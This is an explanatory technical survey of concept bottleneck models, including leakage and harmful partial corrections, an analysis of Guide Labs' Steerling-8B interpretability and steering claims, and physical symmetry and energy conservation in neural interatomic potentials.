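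Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if concepts are missing, the remaining ones can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. Missing concepts leave the first explanation incomplete, but without leakage the second is still complete from the concepts onward. An auditor needs the second explanation, and leakage makes it incomplete.

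### Correcting only some of the concepts

People rarely check every concept, and a model that improves when all its concepts are corrected may get worse when only some are. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage don't prevent this. A correction can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

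The proof uses a small example. Let $C$ be a known concept and $U$ a missing one, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the answer be $Y = C + 3U$. The model predicts $C$, usually correctly, and has an extra channel $Z$ for missing information. $Z$ records whether $U$ differs from the predicted value of $C$ (1 if it does, 0 if not), rather than storing $U$ directly. The final step recovers $U$ by combining $Z$ with that prediction.

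Suppose $C$ and $U$ are both 1, so the right answer is 4, but the model predicts $C = 0$. This differs from $U$, so $Z = 1$. The final step correctly recovers $U = 1$ and outputs $0 + 3 = 3$, which is wrong by 1. A person then correctly changes $C$ to 1. $Z$ is still 1, meaning "different", so the final step computes $U = 0$ and outputs $1 + 0 = 1$, which triples the error. Replacing the coefficient 3 in the formula with a larger number can make the error after the correction as large as one likes.

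Real networks are unlikely to store information in exactly this way, so the researchers also trained models on the bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. The harm was greater when the concept set left out more of the information needed for the task.

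They then added a second penalty. For a random set $S$ of corrected concepts and one further concept $i$, it charges the model for any increase in its loss $L$:

$$\max\big(0,\; L_{S \cup \{i\}} - L_S\big)$$

Training can reduce this penalty only by changing the extra channel and the final step, so the penalty can't distort the concept predictions. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

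These percentages overstate the harm because they count any increase in loss, however small. But the losses are averages over many birds, and a correction that does almost no harm on average can still be badly wrong for one bird or one patient. The random orders may also differ from those an expert would choose. And some of the harm may not come from leakage. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one of several related concepts can produce a combination that the final step was not trained on, even if no concepts are missing.

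### When leakage harms oversight

Leakage does the most harm when it is inside the named variables. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes, so the tumour grade variable may encode that too. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change what the model has encoded about the spread. Editing the grade can therefore be unsafe even if the displayed grade is accurate for every patient in the test data.

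Leakage mainly compensates for missing concepts when the extra information has its own channel, as with Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts, and the named variables pass the tests for leakage. If the final step is a weighted sum, the radiologist can see how much of a grade came from that channel and treat that part as unexplained. The developer should also have tested the kind of corrections the radiologist will make, changing one or two concepts at a time and choosing them as she would. If these conditions hold, the more accurate model is the better choice for her.

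An auditor looking for failures that nobody has predicted needs more than this. The extra channel can carry a mark left by one hospital's scanner as easily as a real medical finding, and corrections that work well on familiar data wouldn't reveal the mark. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections much less reliable when the data change, and that it may help a model exploit accidental patterns. The paper doesn't rebut these concerns, on the grounds that neural networks in general have the same problem. They do, but that is one of the main reasons to want a concept layer. For this kind of audit, a developer would do better to accept the lower accuracy of rounded concepts, or to keep adding concepts until the extra channel contributes very little.

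## Routing a language model through named concepts

A knee grader chooses among four grades, but a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of about 100,000 and may be writing about anything. The first concept bottlenecks for text did something simpler. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), one of them classified texts with the help of GPT-4, but needed so many queries that its developers could apply it to only 250 texts. Sun and colleagues set out to remove that limit and to build a model that could write text as well as classify it. Its concepts were still specific to each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news stories.

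Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and published a detailed paper on it that June. The model is meant for text of any kind and has 33,732 named concepts, taken from the Atlas list. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The company's business depends on this approach, which its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, promotes in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) as a new paradigm for AI. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from the company, so its claims need more checking than usual.

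### How concepts add up to a word's score

An ordinary language model turns the text it has read into a list of activations $h$, called the hidden state. Steerling-8B's has 4,096 numbers. For each token $y$ (a word or part of a word), the output layer has a list $W_y$ of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token's score:

$$\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$$

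Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

The network that computes $h$ is called a transformer. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the transformer and the output layer, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from the named concepts, which the company calls "known". Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The model adds up the directions, weighted by their activations, to get $\hat k$. The second part, $\hat u$, is built the same way from 101,196 "unknown" concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is what is left over.

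Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a person has no more than 160 contributions to read, plus the residual.

Guide Labs gives an example in which a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The model warns about risk and recommends diversifying. The concepts that contributed most to one passage of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These fit the passage well, but they mostly describe its topic, which anyone can see by reading it, and don't explain why the model advised diversifying instead of putting everything into the one stock.

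That reasoning, if there was any, took place in the transformer's 32 layers, which are as opaque as any other model's. The concept module has only about 4% of the model's parameters and receives the hidden state after those layers have finished. The company says it doesn't claim the whole model is understandable. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead puts concept bottlenecks at successive layers, though for understanding text rather than writing it.

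### Why an exact sum proves little

Guide Labs stresses that the decomposition is exact, but any decomposition with a residual is exact. Take any vector $r$, even a random one, and

$$h = r + (h - r)$$

Steerling-8B computes its residual as $h - \hat k - \hat u$. If someone scrambled every concept activation and let the model recompute the residual, the residual would cancel the change and the model would write the same text. Changing a concept's activation affects the output only if the residual is held fixed or removed.

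*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the similar objection that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't affect its decisions.

Guide Labs' earlier design was less open to this objection. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a model without a residual, in which every prediction had to come from the concepts, and reported that it was almost as accurate as an ordinary model. But when the company later removed the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, performance dropped sharply. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. The company therefore kept the residual.

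Compression of the unknown concepts may partly explain this result. Storing a separate direction for each concept would take too many parameters, so the model builds all 101,196 directions from the same 256 basic ones. However many concepts are active, their sum can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the residual has to carry most of what lies outside those 256. In the company's tests, compression reduced the concepts' share of the scores from about 90% to 80%.

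Guide Labs also says the design avoids superposition, because each concept has its own direction. But 33,732 directions can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, so they must overlap. The advantage is that researchers know the directions from the start and don't have to search for them.

Guide Labs has some evidence that the concepts matter. Training randomly drops part of the residual (10% at first and 30% later), so the model can't depend on it completely. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. The known and unknown concepts together therefore hold most of what those tests require, but the result doesn't show how much the known concepts hold by themselves.

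### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first measures how well the model predicts text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so training hides random tokens in a passage and the model fills them in. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with the gaps it is most confident about.

The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels. A label states only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage of about 150 tokens, without stating where. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, the model's probability that the concept appears at least once is

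$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1$, or about 0.93, so one clear instance is enough to produce a high value. But over 150 tokens, an activation of 0.01 at every token gives 0.78. The model can therefore score fairly well on this loss without locating the concept.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave out:

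$$\| \hat u - (h - \hat k_{\text{true}}) \|^2$$

where $\hat k_{\text{true}}$ is what the known part would be if every label were predicted correctly. Without this loss, the residual could take over most of the work.

The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the model is less likely to store "football" a second time under an unnamed concept. But the loss only detects linear relationships. For example, an unnamed concept that is active when exactly one of two named concepts is present could be uncorrelated with each of them, even though the two together determine it completely.

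### Why training starts with the true labels

At the start of training, the model's concept predictions are close to random, so an output layer trained on them would learn nonsense. The loss on text can also cause leakage. Guide Labs deals with both problems by computing $\hat k$ from the labels instead of the predictions, as Koh and colleagues did in independent training.

A model trained only in this way would be unprepared for use, when there are no labels. The company therefore gradually substitutes the labels less often, going from always to half the time during pretraining, then to never in a later stage. The unknown concepts have no labels, so at first the model uses $h - \hat k_{\text{true}}$ in their place. The "true" labels come from the Atlas annotator, so they contain its mistakes.

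The company tested this schedule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Another language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly matched the concept's label. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when training kept using the labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when their use fell to zero early on. The model performed equally well on text either way, so a developer who tracked only capability would not have noticed that the concepts matched their labels less well.

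### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability relative to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions. Besides the three conditions that the knee grader illustrated (agreement, interpretation and coverage), a model has to meet two more, nativeness and validity:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. |
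| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description accurately states what it encodes. |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported. |

Nativeness, agreement and validity are conditions on the arithmetic, while the other two concern what the variables mean to people. The company's example of leakage, a "sports" variable that also encodes gender, can meet all three arithmetic conditions but fail interpretation.

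Steerling-8B meets some of these conditions only in a narrow sense. It formally satisfies nativeness, but the residual cancels any change in the concepts unless someone holds the residual fixed. Agreement is exact if a person changes a concept inside the module and nothing else, because the score is a weighted sum, as in the simplified knee grader. But the company's main steering method adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at several layers inside the transformer, and the weighted sum doesn't describe how later layers process that change.

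The company found that, after pretraining, steering had no effect at any strength for about a third of the concepts it tested. It concluded that the model had never encountered steering in training. It then added four short training phases in which the model practised responding to it.

Validity is also the reason for using a diffusion model. To test how much an answer depended on a word in the prompt, a researcher can replace the word with the mask used for hidden tokens in training. The model has learned to treat the mask as missing information, so this is a fair test. The company's usual method instead adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the mask to the real word. The points in between are mixtures of the two that never appear in training.

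Guide Labs also advertises tracing outputs to training data. Its February announcement refers to training data that "drove the output", but the June paper claims only that the search finds similar passages. Similar passages may help someone look for a source, but they don't show that the model would have answered differently if it hadn't been trained on them.

### The claim that the cost stays fixed

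The company's most important claim for other developers is that legibility adds a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with the model. To test this, Guide Labs trained four families of models: ordinary models that predict the next token, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. Within each family, it varied the model's size at four levels of compute, found the lowest loss at each level, and fitted a power law:

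$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the compute and $L^*$ is the lowest loss. A more negative $\alpha$ means loss falls faster as compute grows. A second power law describes how the best model size grows with compute. The table gives the two exponents and the fitted loss at unlimited compute, with 90% intervals in brackets. The fitted loss comes from a separate formula.

| Family | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Loss at unlimited compute |
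|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.55) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.62 (0.57 to 0.71) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.71) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.60) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

In both pairs, the concept model and the ordinary model have different loss exponents, with intervals that don't overlap, so the concept module doesn't raise loss by the same proportion at every level of compute. According to these fits, ten times as much compute reduces the loss of an ordinary diffusion model by about 11% and that of a concept model by about 15%. If the fits held at any scale, the concept models would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

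Guide Labs doesn't believe that, and gives a good reason. Every model in the experiment has the same list of concepts. The smallest has 9 million parameters without the concept module and 83 million with it, so most of its compute goes to concepts. This handicap shrinks as the models grow, which makes the concept models appear to improve unusually fast. Because the gap started artificially wide, its narrowing doesn't show whether it would later level off, disappear or widen again. A fixed penalty is a reasonable guess, but these results don't establish it.

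The experiment also covers a smaller range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" the company claims. Its concept models used between $10^{19}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 30. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The most direct way to measure any performance lost to the concept module at that size would be to compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the module. Guide Labs compares it with other developers' models instead.

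The company also used its small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss, with a formula that accounts for model size and the amount of training data. The formula predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, while the forecast implied between 13 and 14. A simple extrapolation of the power law predicted 2.25, so the better formula is useful to anyone planning to train such a model. But it forecasts one concept model's loss from other concept models, so it doesn't show how much better an ordinary model would have been.

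### How Steerling-8B compares with ordinary models

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows the base models' average scores on seven tests and their scores on one of those tests, GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. It also shows average scores on six tests after each developer trained its model to follow instructions.

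| Model | Compute | Base average | Maths problems | Instruction-trained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 55.4 |

The 10% is relative to the average score of the other six base models, 57.8. Steerling-8B beats two of them, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, and is 8 to 16 points behind the rest. Its lead over those two comes entirely from the maths problems, where its score rose from 14 to 44 after the company added more maths to the training data. It scores below both on HellaSwag and two other tests of everyday reasoning.

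LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison, because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much compute. It scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B. After instruction training the gap is 21 points, and Steerling-8B is about 26% below the average of the five other models. The data and training methods differ, so the concept module may be responsible for little of this. Guide Labs blames some of its model's early weaknesses on other choices, such as hiding too many tokens late in pretraining. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can still be useful, but not how much the module lowers performance.

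### What the interpretability scores leave out

The company's other main claim is that larger models become easier to understand. All four of its measures improved with compute: how well the known concepts match their labels in new text, how separate they are from the unknown ones, how much of each score comes from concepts, and how well the tokens each concept promotes fit its name. The trend is noisy, with the fitted curves explaining between 50% and 73% of the variation between models. A different measure of concept detection, used earlier by Ismail and colleagues, stayed flat as models grew.

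For Steerling-8B, the share of the score that comes from concepts is 0.876, slightly below the 0.919 that the small models predicted. The formula is

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

The formula counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could score close to 1 even if the named ones contribute hardly anything. It also ignores whether contributions cancel out. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 2 and the residual adds 1. The formula gives 83%, although the concepts and the residual each account for half of the final score of 2.

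A more serious problem is that a model chooses between tokens by comparing their scores, so the concepts' share of one token's score may not explain the choice. If the concepts add 8 to both "Paris" and "London", and the residual adds 1 to "Paris" and nothing to "London", the concepts account for 89% of the score for "Paris", but "Paris" scores higher only because of the residual. To explain the choice, an auditor would need the contributions to the difference between the scores, which the same decomposition can provide.

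The average rating for how well the promoted tokens fit a concept's name is 3.77 out of 5. This is decent, and no pretraining loss directly trains for it, so it is some evidence that the names are meaningful. But it measures a concept's effect on the output, not when the concept becomes active. To assess that, the company reports a score of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, where 50% is chance. This score measures agreement with the annotator's labels, so the model scores higher when it repeats the annotator's mistakes.

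Guide Labs later found that instruction training slightly increased both the concepts' share and the ratings, but made the known and unknown concepts overlap more. The company doesn't know why.

### Can people control the model through its concepts?

Steering is a better test than any of these scores because it requires the concepts to affect the text. Guide Labs picked 72 concepts at random, steered the model towards each, and had another language model rate the results from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the concept and how well they were written. After pretraining, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality.

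The extra training for steering helped, and the finished model scored 1.25 and 1.06. An average that penalises imbalance between the two scores gives 1.15, compared with 1.16 for prompting the earlier version. Steering therefore expresses a concept more strongly than prompting does but produces worse text, and neither method is clearly better overall.

Overseers will often want to remove a concept instead of adding one. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates this with a prompt that leads the model to give instructions for making explosives. The company identifies the concepts behind the output, then suppresses them. This one example doesn't show how often the method works.

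Suppressing a concept can also raise the scores of unrelated tokens. When the company subtracted a concept about publishing, words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, as intended, but the scores of tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. The vectors for these tokens point partly away from the publishing direction, so subtracting the concept raises their scores. The company now reduces only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

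A concept can be active without the model writing about it. Guide Labs found that a concept could be highly active while its direction mainly promoted filler words, so it added a loss that rewards words associated with the concept. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) warns that controlling concept bottleneck models by a different method, working backwards from a classifier, can fail silently. A person steering such a model therefore has to check the text as well as the concept display.

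The main independent test of Steerling-8B is discouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked it to identify which patients needed urgent attention, using cases that physicians had already judged. In the set they used for steering, the model had missed 85 urgent cases and caught 47. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of emergency and tried several settings for their activations. The best setting, strangely, was to switch these concepts off, which corrected 17 misses but made 25 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

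Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's computation, partly because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. That figure is weak evidence because the model's design allows at most 32 of the 33,732 concepts to be active for each token, and the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts. Nearly all the activations should be close to zero even if the active concepts contribute a lot.

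The model could also barely tell urgent cases from harmless ones, which limited what steering could achieve. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the urgent ones and 30% of the harmless ones. The version available at the time was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The researchers also seem to have let it choose its words partly at random, in which case some answers would have changed without any steering. They replaced activations inside the concept module, whereas Guide Labs steers through the transformer's layers.

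The result is still a warning to anyone who hopes to correct a model by adjusting its concepts. Basu and colleagues got better results with a post-hoc method on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. They found a direction in its activations that separated the emergencies it had caught from those it had missed, then added a large multiple of that direction to the activations. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. They seem to have tested the direction on the same cases they used to find it, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A fairer test of Steerling-8B would use a task it already does reasonably well, with concepts chosen by name before anyone sees the answers. It would also include a second run of the unchanged model to measure how many answers change by chance.

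## Building physical laws into a model

Concept labels give meanings to a model's variables one at a time, whereas physical laws constrain how quantities relate. These laws often hold far beyond the collected data. Researchers have most closely studied how to build them into networks that simulate atoms.

These models take the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and predict the group's energy and the force on each atom. Chemists can calculate both from quantum mechanics, but the standard method is slow. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* that the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Doubling the system therefore takes eight times as much computation. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, recalculates the forces, and repeats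 this up to millions of times, so small violations of a physical law can add up.

### Three ways to impose a law

The most flexible way is a penalty for violating an equation. Suppose a network predicts the height $h(t)$ of a falling ball. Without air resistance, its acceleration should be $-g$, so $h''(t) + g$ should be zero. Whatever it comes to instead is the residual, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h''(t_i) + g\big)^2$$

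The developer can calculate the penalty at times when nobody measured the ball, which helps when data are scarce. But the penalty doesn't rule out violations. Training will leave some in place if they improve the network's fit to the data, and the network can still break the law at times the developer didn't check.

A stricter method is to choose a form of output that can't break the law. A network can predict only the energy $V$ and calculate the force on each atom $j$ as the negative gradient of that energy:

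$$f_j = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial r_j}$$

Forces of this form conserve energy whatever the network's weights are.

The developer can also design every layer to respect a symmetry. Rotating a molecule should leave its energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it, which is equivariance. One layer with this property is

$$f_i = \sum_j \varphi\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)\,(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\varphi$ can be any learned function of distance. Rotating the molecule doesn't change the distances, so $\varphi$ stays the same, while the arrows $r_i - r_j$ between atoms rotate, and the output rotates with them. Moving the whole molecule changes nothing, because only differences between positions enter the formula.

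### How a model can create energy from nothing

Computing forces from an energy requires an extra backward pass through the network. A network that predicts the forces directly skips this pass and runs two to three times as fast, which matters a great deal in a simulation with millions of steps. But its forces may not correspond to any energy.

Suppose a model predicts that an atom at position $(x, y)$ feels no sideways force and an upward force of $0.1x$. The atom starts at the origin and moves counterclockwise around a square with sides of length 1. It gains no energy along the bottom or the top, because there is no sideways force. It gains $0.1$ units of energy going up the right-hand side, where $x = 1$, and none coming down the left-hand side, where $x = 0$ and so the upward force is zero. The atom returns to its starting point with $0.1$ units more energy, and each further lap adds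 another $0.1$.

Forces derived from an energy can't do this. The energy an atom gains along each side is then the drop in $V$ between two corners, and for corners A, B, C and D the drops cancel:

$$(V_A - V_B) + (V_B - V_C) + (V_C - V_D) + (V_D - V_A) = 0$$

The same holds for any closed path and any number of atoms.

There is also a way to detect the problem without moving anything. In the example, the upward force changes with $x$ at a rate of 0.1, but the sideways force doesn't change with $y$. If both forces came from an energy, these two rates would be the same second derivative of $V$ and would have to be equal. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, put all such rates into a matrix $J$ and measure how far it is from being symmetric:

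$$a = \frac{\lVert J - J^{\top} \rVert}{2\,\lVert J \rVert}$$

This is 0 for forces that conserve energy and 1 for forces with no energy-conserving part. In the square example it is about 0.7.

A developer could add $a$ to the training loss as a penalty, but this takes a lot of computation. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, so 4,005 pairs of entries in the matrix have to match, and calculating the matrix can take 90 derivative passes for each training example. Training on transformed copies of the data works for rotations but not for energy conservation, which isn't a symmetry of the input. Building energy conservation into the form of the network's output is therefore the only practical way to guarantee it.

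### What happens without energy conservation

Bigi and colleagues trained the same kind of network both ways on data about liquid water. The direct version's force errors were about 30% higher. Its asymmetry $a$ was only 0.004, the lowest of the four direct models they compared. In a simulation of isolated water, whose temperature should stay roughly constant, it still heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and useful simulations often last thousands of picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose direct model that hadn't been trained on this data, heated the water ten times as fast.

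Researchers often control temperature in simulations with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds. A thermostat that corrected each atom separately kept the temperature right, but at the strongest setting it slowed the atoms' diffusion about fivefold. The simulation then has to run longer to cover the same changes, which uses up the time saved by predicting forces directly. Another thermostat rescaled all the speeds together. With ORB, it held the average temperature within about one degree of the target, so monitoring only the average would not have revealed that the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

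The remedy they propose is a hybrid that can produce both kinds of force. The simulation uses direct forces at most steps and corrects them with energy-based forces at every $M$th step. If energy-based forces take $F$ times as long to calculate, the average step takes

$$1 + \frac{F - 1}{M}$$

times as long as with direct forces alone. With $F = 2$ and $M = 8$ this is about 1.13. In practice the hybrid was about 20% slower than direct forces, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation.

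Predicting forces directly can also speed up training. Fu and colleagues, at Meta, first trained a network this way, then removed the force output and fine-tuned the network to derive forces from the energy it predicts. This cut training time by 40%.

They also found that the energy-based form isn't enough. A simulation moves in finite steps, so it conserves energy well only if the predicted energy varies smoothly. Some models limit how many neighbours of each atom they consider, and when one neighbour replaces another, the predicted energy jumps. A version of Meta's model with such a limit had nearly the same force error on test data as the version without it (44.1 versus 44.0 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), but it failed to conserve energy in simulations. The direct-force version had a slightly lower error, 43.6, and its energy drifted too. Developers therefore can't tell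 from ordinary test accuracy whether a model conserves energy.

### Which symmetries a model can learn

Training examples can teach some symmetries much more easily than others. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many transformed copies of an example would cover each symmetry. They assume that moving an atom by 0.1 ångströms (a hundred-billionth of a metre) can change the energy substantially.

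| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (a kind of mirror image) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifting the contents of a repeating box 10 ångströms wide | about 1 million |
| Relabelling 30 neighbouring atoms | about $3 \times 10^{32}$ |

The rotation figure is the number of patches 0.1 ångströms wide needed to cover a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms, roughly how far away an important neighbour might be. That number is manageable for a large dataset, especially since similar arrangements of atoms already appear in it at many angles. Nearly all modern models of atoms therefore build in shifts and relabelling, and researchers disagree mainly about rotation. When they call a model "unconstrained", they usually mean it has to learn rotation from data.

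The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had rotational equivariance built into its architecture, but AlphaFold 3 dropped this in 2024 and learned from transformed examples instead. According to Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, its developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit. Many other groups have since made the same change, as Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*

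### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

AlphaFold 3 looks like another case of the bitter lesson, but controlled comparisons give a more mixed picture.

Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network received the scene at two moments and had to predict the next. They trained an ordinary transformer and one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, with budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. At every budget, the equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary one's. Their fitted curves for compute $C$ are

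$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

On these curves, the ordinary model's error is about 2.3 times the equivariant model's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The exponents are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be constant.

The equivariant model's lead was much larger when data were scarce. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies, let the ordinary model close that gap after thousands of passes through the data. With plentiful fresh data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead. Augmentation can therefore make up for a shortage of data, though in this experiment it didn't do the same for compute.

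The equivariant model's practical advantage may be smaller than its halved error suggests. According to the fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. But the researchers measured compute in theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. Better software could narrow that difference. The researchers also built physics into the ordinary transformer by making it move each object as a rigid body, which had substantially improved performance in early tests.

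Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that the advantage of building symmetry into models of atoms grows with compute. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted the error $L$ to a power law in compute $C$, $L = F/C^{\gamma}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means that the error falls faster as compute increases.

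| How the network handles rotation | Exponent $\gamma$ | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing built in | 0.14 | 28% |
| Equivariant vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| Distances and angles only | 0.26 | 44% |
| Equivariant higher-order quantities | 0.40 | 60% |

The networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms they process at once, so rotation may not explain the whole difference. A comparison within the last design is more convincing, because giving it finer geometric quantities and changing nothing else made its error fall faster.

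Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried adding five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and penalising wrong predictions on them. Training then took six times as much computation, and the exponent stayed at about 0.14. They tested only this penalty at full scale, and another, based on very small rotations, made training unstable. So in their experiments, scaling improved with equivariant layers but not with a penalty for the same symmetry.

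The 2026 study by Bigi and colleagues is the best evidence on the other side. Their unconstrained model has 730 million parameters and uses a more elaborate, transformer-based design than the plain network in the table. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, it scored 0.924 against 0.925 for Meta's equivariant model, and it made smaller errors in predicting how well materials conduct heat (0.119 against 0.170). It needed more passes through the training data, but each pass took less compute. These results show that a good unconstrained design can compete with the best equivariant ones at a scale people use in practice. They don't refute the scaling result, because the two models didn't have equal compute budgets.

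Direct forces did less well in the same study. The researchers used the model to move the atoms of 256,963 crystal structures until the forces nearly vanished, then checked whether each crystal had kept its original symmetry. By a strict criterion, 70% kept it with energy-based forces but only 16% with direct forces. By a looser criterion, the figures were 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were small. Even so, direct-force models with equal or better test accuracy often did worse in practical calculations. For models of atoms, developers can reasonably leave rotation to training, but they have good reason to build in energy conservation.

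### How unconstrained networks learn a symmetry

If a network learns a symmetry by itself, people may be able to find out how. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) rotate an input in many ways, rotate each prediction back, and measure how much the results vary. A perfectly equivariant model's results wouldn't vary. In a typical case, the variation was 10% of the model's ordinary error for energy and 31% for directly predicted forces, so failures of symmetry were a minor part of its error.

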